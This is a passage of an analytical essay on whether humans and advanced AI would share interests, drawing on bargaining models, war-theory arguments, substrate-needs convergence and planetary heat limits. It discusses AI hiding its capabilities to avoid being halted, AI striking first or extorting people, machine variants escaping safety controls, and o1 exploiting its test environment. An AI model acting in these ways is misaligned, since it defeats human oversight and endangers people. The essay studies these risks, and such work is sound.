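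Training may also produce an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If the stand-in changes only half as much as real welfare, an AI with α = 0.9 will bargain like one with α = 0.82 that cares about real welfare. That value is above the minimum at κ = 10, though still too low if the AI has all the bargaining power, and well below the minimum at κ = 100.

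### Who benefits from being needed

In the bargaining described so far, people act as one party. In practice an AI would deal with particular companies, cities and workers, and it could play them off against one another. Suppose it needs technicians, and two identical cities can each supply as many as it wants. Life in each city was worth 10 to its residents before AI and would be worth 6 without a deal. If one city asks for terms worth 8, the other can ask for 7 and get the deal. The cities keep undercutting each other until the terms are worth only 6, however badly the AI needs technicians. The cookie seller is in the same position, because Arnault can buy a cookie from anyone.

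The two cities could escape by bargaining jointly. More generally, Mohseni shows that dependence protects people only if someone controls a bottleneck, an input that the AI can't buy from a rival seller. Advanced chips may be one. Some researchers want to govern AI by controlling them, but the leverage would belong to whoever controlled the chips.

Mohseni calculated an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ is about 0.92. To stay above its own baseline, the rest of the population needs alignment of α = 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The gap comes entirely from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the small group on both, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The assumptions seem plausible for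 people whom an AI can easily replace with one another.

### Promises that a growing AI cannot keep

Two sides may fail to make a deal even when it would benefit both. War destroys things, so there is nearly always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. Political scientists have studied for decades why rational sides might fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Peter Salib's co-author Goldstein finds the usual reasons especially strong between humans and AI. He considers only AI with roughly human-level power, because there is little bargaining to study when one side is far more powerful.

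One reason is that power shifts. Suppose people and AI will divide one unit of resources a year for ten years. A war now would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and people would have a 70 per cent chance of winning the rest. Over the ten years, people would expect 5.6 units from the war and the AI 2.4. Both would prefer to split everything 60 to 40, which would give people 6 units and the AI 4.

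But suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent after the first year. From then on it could expect 0.72 a year from a war and would refuse any peace that gave it less, so people could get at most 0.28 a year. Even if the AI gave people everything in the first year, they would get at most 3.52 over the ten years, less than the 5.6 they could expect from attacking at once. They therefore do better to attack, and an AI that sees this coming has a reason to strike first. Neither side wants this war, and together they lose a fifth of everything, but they cannot avoid it because the AI cannot make a believable promise to keep to the 60 to 40 split once it is strong enough to demand more.

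Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of growing Athenian power. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks AI could grow in power faster and less predictably than any state has, partly because AI systems may help improve AI. Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than steady growth, which may leave time to adjust the terms of a bargain. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch, for example, would be weaker and so less able to defend the rest of the deal.

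Each side might also misjudge the other. If people and the AI each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 0.56 of a unit from war and refuse to settle for less. Those demands add up to 1.12 units, so no division of one unit could satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought an AI before. Any war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities for fear of losing their own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

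Mohseni adds that an AI may have good reason to hide what it can do. Suppose people would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and tests catch 60 per cent of those that hide their abilities, hiding has an expected value of 4 and is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. This is true whether or not the AI cares about people, since both kinds want to continue, so people couldn't infer an AI's values from catching it hiding its abilities. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are rare enough that people would let an AI continue after a low score. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests. A rule that halts AI above a certain level of capability could therefore make the tests useless when people needed them.

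In Mohseni's version of the promise problem, which does not involve war, people choose whether to halt AI development or let it continue. A halt can be wasteful because both sides might do better under a later agreement, but the AI has no way to guarantee that agreement. Moderate alignment can make cooperation harder to sustain. In one example, Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI had no alignment, people made wasteful halts in 65 per cent of cases. When alignment (α) was 0.8, they did so in 86 per cent, because the kinder AI had already given them a very good deal and they had more to lose. Wasteful halts disappeared only when α rose above about 0.995.

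If the AI could make a binding promise to give people a share later, they would not need wasteful halts to the transition. Mohseni advises developing ways to make such promises while people can still stop the transition, because any terms they agree later will reflect the AI's greater strength. Goldstein suggests slowing the shift in power by capping growth in AI capabilities. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, or a share in democratic government. These arrangements might make a peaceful settlement easier to reach, but territory would also give an AI a place to build the industry it would need to become independent of people.

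### Mitochondria, livestock and horses

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, which seems to weaken this pessimistic case. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy inside our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Farm animals are far less powerful than farmers, but there are billions of them.

Mohseni answers that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, so the host controls them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way of doing their job. Farmers likewise decide which animals breed. If people were in the position of livestock, they might survive in large numbers, but those who hope for mutualism want something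 better.

Tractors and motor vehicles took over the work of horses, which Smith also used as a warning, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules. *You are not a horse* objects that when this argument is extended to people, the claim that AI will become a perfect substitute for human labour "is doing all the work". It adds that even horses were replaced in several steps. That is a good reason not to treat the outcome as settled, but Mohseni's argument doesn't require a perfect substitute. In the example with *s* = 5, exchange fails once an AI keeps 80 per cent of its productivity without people. The horse comparison may also be slightly more hopeful than it looks, since people still keep horses that they enjoy riding, though those horses depend on human affection, which is closer to alignment than to exchange.

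### An AI that leaves people alone

Economic growth might shrink the share of resources people need until providing it hardly mattered to an AI. In Mohseni's model, this happens when *s* rises. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while *s* rises from 5 to 50, people need only 2 per cent of the resources to live as well as before, and the minimum α stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI that doesn't need people and has α = 0 would still lose by giving them 2 per cent. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

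Matthew Barnett argues that an independent AI would have little reason to harm people. In the discussion that follows Barnett (2024), *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he compares people in an AI economy to hunter-gatherers today. A modern state could easily harm hunter-gatherers, but few people have a reason to try because hunter-gatherers rarely stand in anyone's way. He grants that people unintentionally harm wild animals by clearing forests, but he expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements. AIs might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker minds because each could one day be the weaker one.

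*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more broadly that powerful parties with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, and that humans and AGI should be no exception. But indifference offers little reassurance when the indifferent party wants the same land. Farmers and settlers, for example, have taken much of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived.

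Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's argument. If the AI can get all it wants without touching anything people have, people are no worse off than before AI, though mutualism still ends because the two sides no longer gain from each other. People become worse off only if the AI also takes things they need or outbids them for those things. Mohseni and Barnett therefore disagree largely about what AIs will want.

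Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that a settlement between humans and selfish AIs could amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic in return for a large payment, and people would rationally pay. As people's power to resist fell, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered them a painless death in exchange for everything they owned. Barnett answered that AIs would create so much new wealth that even victims of extortion would end up better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this. In Mohseni's terms, Barnett is betting that people's share will stay above x_h. A very high *s* would make that easier, but it would not force the AI to give people that share.

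People may want to keep the ability to correct an AI, as well as enough to live on. Mohseni works out how much alignment (α) this takes when the AI's goal has a limit and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. If people give control half the weight in their payoff and would correct the AI half the time, α must be at least 0.5 for an AI whose goal is otherwise fully satisfied. If they would always correct it, α must be at least two thirds. More effective oversight interferes more with the AI's goal, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it. Unlike the thresholds for resources, these do not rise with the AI's capability.

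### Who would enforce the law?

Institutions might protect people regardless of what AIs wanted. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, expects AI to stay subservient because people will set its goals. Mohseni replies that the AI's owners would then be the other party in the bargain, and α would measure how much they cared about everyone else. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the relationship reciprocal as humans and AI develop together. Salib and Goldstein's legal rights for AI and Robin Hanson's shared law also rely on institutions.

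Mohseni agrees that laws could keep people above their baseline if those laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage. But someone would have to enforce them. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on its goodwill. If the law were instead a constraint built into the AI, that would be a form of alignment.

This reply is less convincing against Hanson, who expected AIs to uphold the law because they need it for dealing with one another. An AI might then enforce a person's property rights without caring about the person. Mohseni's model would treat this enforcement as a penalty for breaking the law. With *s* = 5 and θ = 1, the penalty would have to exceed a fifth of the AI's full output to deter it. Human threats shrink relative to a growing AI, but penalties imposed by other AIs could grow with it. Hanson's idea could therefore work in principle, unless the AIs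 agreed to exclude people from the law's protection.

Byrnes thinks the AIs probably would agree, since wiping out people and taking their property could benefit all of them. He and Barnett disagree about why laws work among humans. Barnett argues that societies have learned to cooperate because cheating usually fails, and that rational AIs would learn the same. Byrnes thinks laws work because people have an inborn wish to fit in, which makes almost everyone willing to shame and punish the few who break the rules. He doubts that laws would hold if nearly every judge, police officer and citizen were looking for a safe way to cheat. Selfish AIs could still cooperate, he says, but only if something powerful watched them closely. People can hardly count on being able to do that once AI no longer needs them.

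### Insatiable goals and rising independence

The inequalities in Mohseni's model follow from its definitions. If resources are limited and an AI neither needs, fears nor cares about people, then any resources it leaves to them are a loss to it. The model cannot show that such an AI will exist. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain harder and have less to fear from them, while people will have more to lose from a conflict.

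The claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned depends on a further premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals. Under this premise, as capability grows, the value of extra resources to the AI rises without limit relative to their value to people at x_h. Mohseni reran every combination of values without this premise. In the hardest cases, where the AI was very independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm, the typical α needed fell from 0.98 to 0.51. No case needed an α of 0.9 or more. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something could therefore be safe to live with even if it were far from perfectly aligned.

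Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect AI to have insatiable goals. If a company built an AI that went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about pawns, but it fights for every one because that helps it win. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program to get a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found an unintended way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret.

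The chess and security examples are evidence of persistence, not of insatiability. Stockfish plays hard to win but stops when the game is over, and o1 had no further use for the computer once it had the secret. Yudkowsky's more theoretical arguments are more relevant. A mind with a hundred goals would want the whole output of the Sun if just one of those goals had no upper limit. Even a lazy AI might find that building a successor that wasn't lazy took the least effort. These arguments make insatiable goals plausible for at least some AIs, and one such AI might be enough if nothing restrained it. They don't show that developers can't build AIs that are content with a fixed amount, and Mohseni lists making AI goals satiable among the tasks to finish while people still have leverage.

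The claim that AI will become more independent of people is a separate assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The same criticism applies to any forecast drawn from Mohseni's model. Mohseni grants that AI might never stop depending on people if progress stalls or the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do. With *s* = 5, an AI that stayed at θ = 0.7 could keep trading with people to both sides' benefit, as long as people could bargain for at least a fifth of the resources.

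## Do machines and living things need the same planet?

An AI that no longer needed people might still want the same kind of planet they do. James Lovelock thought it would, because too much heat would destroy both AI and people. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and his student Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, argue instead that machines able to maintain themselves would gradually remake the Earth to suit machines, killing all other life, whatever goals people had given them. They call this substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon and metal for computers, or water and carbon compounds for living things. If Landry and Ellen are right, humans and AI have no lasting shared interest in the state of the planet.

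### From spare parts to a changed planet

Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, considers only self-sufficient AI, which can do without people entirely. The argument runs as follows:

1. Machine parts wear out, so the AI has to make new ones. It therefore runs mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. The parts and the software vary, because the AI learns new code, changes its hardware and connects old parts in new ways.
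3. Some variants happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. These variants spread.
4. The conditions that help machines harm living things.
5. No control system can correct every such change, so the changes build up until people cannot survive.

An AI may build more computers because they help it reach a goal, but in Ellen's account a variant can spread without any goal or plan. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The parasite is far less capable than the rat, but it reaches its next host when a cat eats the rat. Safety controls would slow the machines' spread, so Ellen expects selection to favour variants that escape those controls.

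*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped to edit, argues that people have some chance of not destroying the living world because they would die with it, but that an AI made of other materials lacks this built-in reason for restraint. In the discussion of *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen adds that living things have similar needs because their cells work in similar ways, while machines would form a separate ecosystem. Machines that learned to look after one another would then be more dangerous to people, because they would be better at meeting needs that conflict with human ones.

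The theory resembles the strong version of Gaia, with machines in place of organisms, and has a similar weakness. A machine that clears a forest for its own solar panels gets the electricity, whereas one that spends energy removing oxygen from the air also protects its rivals from rust and so gains no advantage over them. Selection should therefore favour taking land much more strongly than improving the planet for all machines. This is only partly reassuring, since people could still die from the loss of farmland, or from pollution that did not benefit the machines.

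### How much control would be enough?

Ellen divides control into detecting what is happening, modelling it, simulating what will follow, comparing that with what people want, and correcting the difference. Every stage has limits. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* contrasts a gas in a closed box, whose pressure is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny error in measuring their positions eventually ruins the forecast. If AI's effects on the world behave like the three bodies, even a superintelligence could not foresee them.

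But control doesn't always require foresight. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without predicting the weather, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. One critic in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* pointed out that engineers run complicated systems with very few failures, and that backups can cancel small errors before they grow. A defender of the theory replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even though Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it.

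How good the controls must be depends on how fast the harmful variants spread. Suppose a variant grows by a fraction *g* each round relative to other machines, and the controls remove a fraction *c* of it each round. It spreads only if:

(1 + g) × (1 − c) > 1

If *g* is 5 per cent, even very imperfect controls can stop the variant, because they need to remove only about 4.8 per cent of it per round. If they cannot detect it at all, it grows from one machine in a million to half of all machines in about 283 rounds, or 24 years at one round a month.

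The speed of selection is therefore not a decisive objection. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among machines would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years, but gives no calculation for it. Ellen argues that this selection would be much faster than biological evolution because factories can copy hardware in days or months, code can spread without much matter moving, and the first self-sufficient machines would inherit software and infrastructure that already worked. A critic of *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), Ellen's shorter version of the argument, replied that deliberate engineering is faster still, so an AI could redesign itself before selection had changed it much.

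The same critic suggested that many copies of an AI could check one another's software and switch off any corrupted copy. If ten checkers each miss one fault in ten, independently, only one fault in 10 billion will get past all ten. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, similarly says in the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025) that once AI systems are reliable enough, people could combine them into something far more reliable.

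Ellen answers that such checks work for a single flipped bit, where the correct value is known, but not for a whole automated economy, where nobody can list every possible fault in advance. This is a serious objection to relying on copies, because they may all miss the same faults. If one fault in a hundred is of a kind that no copy recognises, adding copies will never bring the miss rate below one in a hundred. However, a control system doesn't have to recognise the faulty variant if it can measure the damage. Falling oxygen and poisoned rivers are fairly easy to detect, and slow changes leave time to respond. An AI that cared about people could shut down whatever was causing the damage.

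### Has anyone shown that it is impossible?

Landry and Ellen's theory, as *Substrate Needs Convergence* introduces it, holds that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem cannot, even in principle, be compatible with biological life. This implies that the only safe course is not to build one. *Designing for perpetual control* compares lasting control of such machines to perpetual motion.

Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws. Landry and Ellen would need an equally firm reason to believe that the control required always exceeds the control available. *The Control Problem* omits the formal reasoning to keep the explanation short, and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* treats this step as beyond its scope. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen replied that it uses an unfamiliar analytical language and that readers must first understand the shape of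 the argument. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no reason to accept that sufficient control is impossible. Sandberg, who has discussed the theory with Landry at length, told the Future of Life Institute that it was interesting but that he was not ready to accept it. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls the machines and on the economics and goals that guide what they build.

Critics also need only one workable exception to defeat a claim of impossibility. They have suggested that an AI could keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, switch to another substrate, or work out that the theory was true and shut itself down to protect people. A defender replied that an AI with any other goals might prefer to keep running. Ellen argues that even if some machines were kind, a small group that didn't care could be enough to kill everyone. These replies make the danger more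 believable, but they don't prove that every safeguard must fail.

### What chips need in order to run

Today's computers run well in rooms that suit people. ASHRAE, an engineering society, recommends supplying servers with air at 18 to 27 °C. The chips often reach 60 to 90 °C, and many slow down or switch off near 100 °C, so they need surroundings cool enough to carry away their heat. Engineers are making that requirement less strict. In January 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, announced systems that could use cooling water at 45 °C. NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits for a year at 500 °C, though nobody has built a modern AI chip from silicon carbide.

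People are much more fragile than machines. If the air is so hot and humid that sweat cannot evaporate, even a healthy person at rest in the shade can die within hours. Machines can also work in cold that would kill an unprotected person. Machines can therefore run on a planet that suits people, and on many planets where people would die. Ellen's claim of "mostly non-overlap" between artificial and organic needs is too strong for running computers, but Lovelock was wrong to expect people and machines to have the same limits.

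Cooling also uses water that people may want. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100-megawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 3.6 million litres a day. Closed cooling loops need much less, and data centres can use seawater or treated sewage instead, so an AI's need for water gives it little reason to protect rivers.

As Lovelock expected, oxygen and moisture can damage machines by corroding metal contacts, especially in polluted air, although very dry air brings a risk of static electricity. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a container of dry nitrogen and put it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. This kept oxygen away from the servers without removing it from the sea outside. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft's engineers thought the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping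 into the equipment might explain the difference.

### Could machines keep the harsh conditions indoors?

Making chips involves much harsher conditions than running them. Furnaces at around 2,000 °C turn quartz into silicon, using coal and often wood chips to remove the oxygen. Manufacturers then purify the silicon and melt it at about 1,414 °C to grow crystals. Ellen gives a similar temperature for silicon dioxide, which melts about 300 degrees higher than silicon. The most advanced machines print circuits in a vacuum, because air absorbs the ultraviolet light they use. Other stages use silane, which can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine, which is extremely poisonous. A large factory can use tens of millions of litres of water a day.

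All this happens inside equipment, in a room at about 20 °C where people can breathe. The temperature has to stay steady because even slight warming can distort the patterns on a chip. Manufacturers also need some oxygen to grow insulating layers on silicon. Heating the whole planet would make chip production harder, and a furnace that let its heat escape would waste energy.

Sandberg argues that it will often be cheaper to adapt the machine than the planet. Engineers can build a data centre for the Arctic, the seabed or a desert within months, whereas organisms may need millions of years to adapt. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally, and calls those examples misleading. Ellen's argument relies instead on "innumerable other conditions" that machines would need and could not fully control. Until we know what those conditions are, it is hard to judge whether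 machines could maintain them indoors too.

Still, containing pollution costs money. Chip makers in Silicon Valley let solvents leak into the groundwater even though their own staff lived nearby, and the clean-up has gone on for decades. Machines don't drink the water, so they would have even less reason to pay for better tanks.

### Does physics make computers prefer the cold?

A more fundamental argument for a shared interest in cold comes from the physics of information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

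E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. At 300 K, or 27 °C, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum is proportional to *T*, so an ideal computer would use less energy in a colder place.

The saving on Earth would be small. Cooling the surroundings from 15 °C to 0 °C lowers the limit by only about 5 per cent. Nor would refrigerating the computer help. A refrigerator that moves heat *Q* from a cold temperature T_c to a warmer one T_h needs at least this much work:

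W = Q × (T_h/T_c − 1)

Erasing a bit at a cold temperature T_c releases kT_c ln 2 of heat. Adding the refrigerator's work brings the total energy to kT_h ln 2, the same as erasing the bit at the warm temperature T_h would require.

Real chips use far more energy than the limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts for about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. Even if every calculation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would be using over 100,000 times the minimum energy. Engineers have better reasons to keep such chips cool, because hot chips leak more current and wear out sooner. The limit applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer could avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly.

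If machines ever came close to Landauer's limit, they would have more reason to leave the Earth than to keep it cool. In deep space, at about 3 K, erasing a bit could use about a hundredth of the energy it needs on Earth.

### When the machines themselves heat the planet

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Today this hardly affects the global climate, because human energy use is about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 from the Sun. Growth could change that. At 3 per cent a year, energy use rises a hundredfold in:

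ln 100 / ln 1.03 ≈ 156 years

Energy use would then be 2,000 terawatts, or about 1.7 per cent of the absorbed sunlight. Because temperature varies with the fourth root of the energy absorbed, the Earth would warm by about 255 × 0.017/4, or 1.1 K, before feedbacks. Sandberg also gives a figure of about one degree, and stresses that this warming would occur even if the energy produced no carbon dioxide. Feedbacks would add to the warming. The added heat is about 3.9 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to cause 2.5 to 4 degrees of warming.

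With faster growth, the problem comes much sooner. This table starts from today's 20 terawatts, assumes that all the energy adds new heat, and leaves out feedbacks.

| Energy use compared with today | Warming | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1 K | 78 | 3 |
| 100 times | 1.1 K | 156 | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 10 K | 234 | 10 |
| 3,600 times | 32 K | 277 | 12 |

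In the last row, the Earth's average temperature would reach 47 °C, the point at which Lovelock thought further warming would become irreversible. He expected the Sun to take several hundred million years to create that danger, but growth in energy use could create it in less than three centuries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that unchecked machine growth could kill people through heat, without any intention to harm them. Factories and power stations that built more of themselves could keep multiplying until the main limit was how fast the Earth could shed their heat, and by then it would be too hot for people. This route to disaster is more direct than Landry's because it doesn't require undetected variants or machines that benefit from a hot planet, though it does require that growth continue and that nobody stop it.

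How much the machines' energy use heats the planet depends on the source. Fusion, nuclear fission and fossil fuels all add heat, as would sunlight collected in space and beamed to the ground. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. But they need land. If the ground receives 200 watts per square metre on average and panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, generating 2,000 terawatts would take 50 million square kilometres, about a third of the world's land. A machine economy running on solar panels could therefore avoid overheating the planet and still leave people too little land to grow food.

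The heat that machines produce would eventually harm them, so they share people's interest in limiting it. But people would need that heat to stop growing much sooner. With 10 degrees of warming, being outdoors could become deadly in parts of the tropics, while computers that can be cooled with 45 °C water would still work across most of the world.

### Moving the computers into orbit

Sandberg thinks superintelligent AI's data centres will eventually belong in orbit, where their heat would go straight into space, but in 2025 he still thought cooling would make this too expensive. On the ground, air and water carry heat away from a computer, and the whole top of the atmosphere radiates it into space. There is no air in orbit, so the owner has to build a radiator to get rid of the heat.

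A black surface at 20 °C radiates about 420 watts per square metre, and one at 80 °C about 880. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 2.4 square kilometres of radiating surface at 20 °C but only 1.1 at 80 °C, and sunlight on the surface would increase both areas. Chips may run better cold, but because a hotter radiator can be smaller, engineers would have a strong incentive to develop chips that tolerate heat. Machines using those chips would have less need for a cool Earth.

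These projects are still at the testing stage. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research into solar-powered computing in space. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that it carries four of Google's AI chips, to test how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. A large data centre on the ground may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. The satellite is about the size of a fridge, according to *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* that Google plans a year of experiments.

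If computing did move into orbit on a large scale, humans and AI would share fewer needs and have less to fight over. An AI in orbit would not compete with cities for water or farmland, and its waste heat would not warm the Earth's surface, but it would also lose much of its reason to care how warm the surface was. This would suit the peace Matthew Barnett hopes for, in which people are safe because they are not in the way. It would remove most of the basis for Lovelock's version, which depends on humans and AI both needing a stable planet.

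An AI running in orbit would still depend on Earth while its chips were made there. Radiation and wear would eventually destroy the chips in orbit, so the AI would need working factories, mines and launch sites to replace them. It would have a reason to protect those places from floods and storms, but not necessarily the farms around them. People who controlled the launch sites could refuse to send replacements, and they would keep that leverage until the machines could make chips in space.

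## Does keeping the planet stable require people?

Suppose that AI stays on Earth and wants a stable climate. Lovelock moved from there to the safety of people, but an AI's need for a stable climate could support any of three conclusions:

- AI needs the biosphere, meaning all living things together with the air, water and soil they live in.
- AI needs some people to help keep the climate stable.
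- AI needs people to flourish, which takes more than keeping them alive.

The planet may not need people to control its climate, as Meehan Crist objected to Lovelock. Even if an AI did need human helpers, it might not need many. If keeping the climate stable took the work of 100 million people, an AI would have a reason to keep about one person in 80, plus whoever raised and fed them. It would have a reason to treat them well only if that made them work better, which is more likely for engineers solving new problems than for people clearing drains. Lovelock hoped people would enjoy "a peaceful retirement" early in the Novacene, but he also thought cyborg scientists might exhibit collections of live humans.

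### What does the cooling in Lovelock's examples

In a newspaper interview with Appleyard, Lovelock compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which stays cooler because it evaporates water. He added that marine life keeps the oceans cooler. He concluded that people would be "tolerated because of the useful things we do", but people do none of the cooling in either example.

The conifer is also weak evidence about the whole planet. Evaporation carries heat away from the tree, but the vapour releases that heat when it condenses into cloud. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. A forest therefore cools the planet mainly by making clouds that reflect sunlight or by taking up carbon dioxide, but dark conifers can warm it by covering bright snow.

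Other examples of living things regulating the planet don't involve people either. In the London Review of Books, Crist describes whales that feed at depth and fertilise plankton when they return to the surface. The plankton take up carbon, and some carry it down with them when they die and sink. The conservation writer Simon Mustoe, in *Book review of Novacene*, argues that Lovelock gave plants too much credit and animals too little. But he adds that an established AI might keep ecosystems steady by letting other animals thrive, as they did for millions of years before humans evolved, and that this "doesn't require human beings".

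Appleyard draws a similar lesson from an article Lovelock co-wrote in 1975: "Without us, Gaia would carry on". He still expects cyborgs to preserve biological life, "including us", but they could look after life as a whole and still eliminate some species, possibly including ours.

### Work that people could do for the climate

A better case for people rests on the work they do or could do. They run electricity grids, manage much of the world's land, restore damaged ecosystems, and may one day remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) argues that human technology could enlarge the biosphere. People could use energy from sources such as solar panels to make fresh water and farm deserts instead of clearing wet forests. If that worked, the biosphere could be larger with people than without them, and an AI that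 depended on it would benefit.

Machines could probably take over this work in time. Software already helps balance electricity grids from moment to moment, though people still repair the lines after a storm. A desert irrigation scheme consists largely of panels, pumps and pipes, and an AI that could maintain its own power supply could probably maintain those too. Forests often grow back without help. Mustoe quotes Lovelock's view that reforestation should happen naturally and that planting forests can do harm.

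Machines already do most of the physical work of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Fans blow air over chemicals that bind the gas, and heat then releases it for burial. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) says that technology is unlikely at present to remove carbon faster than people emit it. Today's machines need very roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so removing the 40 billion tonnes that people emit each year would take about 9 terawatts, nearly half of all the energy people use. More human workers would do little to reduce that figure, but better chemistry would reduce it, and AI might find that chemistry faster than people would.

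In *Could a planet really develop a brain?*, an extract from his book *Gaia Wakes* (2025), the economist Topher McDougal imagines AI systems around the world joining into a planetary brain. He considers this possible rather than probable, and expects that people would keep supporting roles but be subordinate to it. In an interview with Ratcliffe, *Sustainability In Your Ear Transcript*, he hopes that people will connect the slow living world with the fast electronic one. But he also expects AI to send and receive more of the world's messages itself, so that fewer pass through people. A planetary brain with its own sensors in forests and oceans might not need people to tell it how the living world was doing.

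### People as the cause of warming

People are also the main reason the climate needs protecting now. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the world was about 1.24 °C warmer in 2015–2024 than before industrialisation, mainly because of greenhouse gases from human activity. Current policies would bring warming to about 3.1 °C this century. An AI that needed a stable climate might therefore want to restrict people.

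In an essay for Merion West, Zoltan Istvan, who writes about transhumanism, expects AGI to want "a stable, biodiverse planet" and to conclude that people are bad stewards of it, because they cut down 40 square miles of rainforest a day and eat about 92 billion land animals a year. He thinks AGI might respond by giving people better technology, curbing their desire for more, going on strike, or using force. Istvan urges people to reduce their carbon footprint before AGI arrives, though he doesn't want to end industrial progress.

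Istvan assumes that an AGI would want the same kind of planet as an intelligent person, which is far from certain. The number of animals people eat might matter to an AI that cared about suffering, but to one that only wanted to keep its chips cool, it would matter mainly because farming produces emissions. The argument from warming is narrower and assumes only that the AI wants a cool planet.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in which the AI has no needs of its own. Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* that Russell imagined an AI with the task of returning carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels. The AI concludes that the easiest way is to get rid of everyone. If its designers forbid killing, it might persuade people to have fewer children until nobody is left. Mustoe imagines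 a milder restriction on people, an end to air travel. Computers already help to manage air travel around the world, and he asks what would stop an AI that felt threatened by climate change from shutting it down.

*Gaia as Solaris* (2022) suggests that a tool-making species could count as a failure of the planet's self-regulation, since humans are the first species able to severely damage their own biosphere. It blames traits that accompany human intelligence, such as aggression and tribal loyalty, rather than intelligence itself. An AI that agreed might try to change people instead of removing them, which many people would also resist.

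### What defenders of shared interest reply

Lovelock accepted that people were heating the planet, but he told Powell that cyborgs would soon find that working with people "in a benevolent way" was much better than war. His prediction is plausible while people can still fight back, but it is less reassuring in Russell's second scenario, in which the AI gets its way by persuasion and nobody fights.

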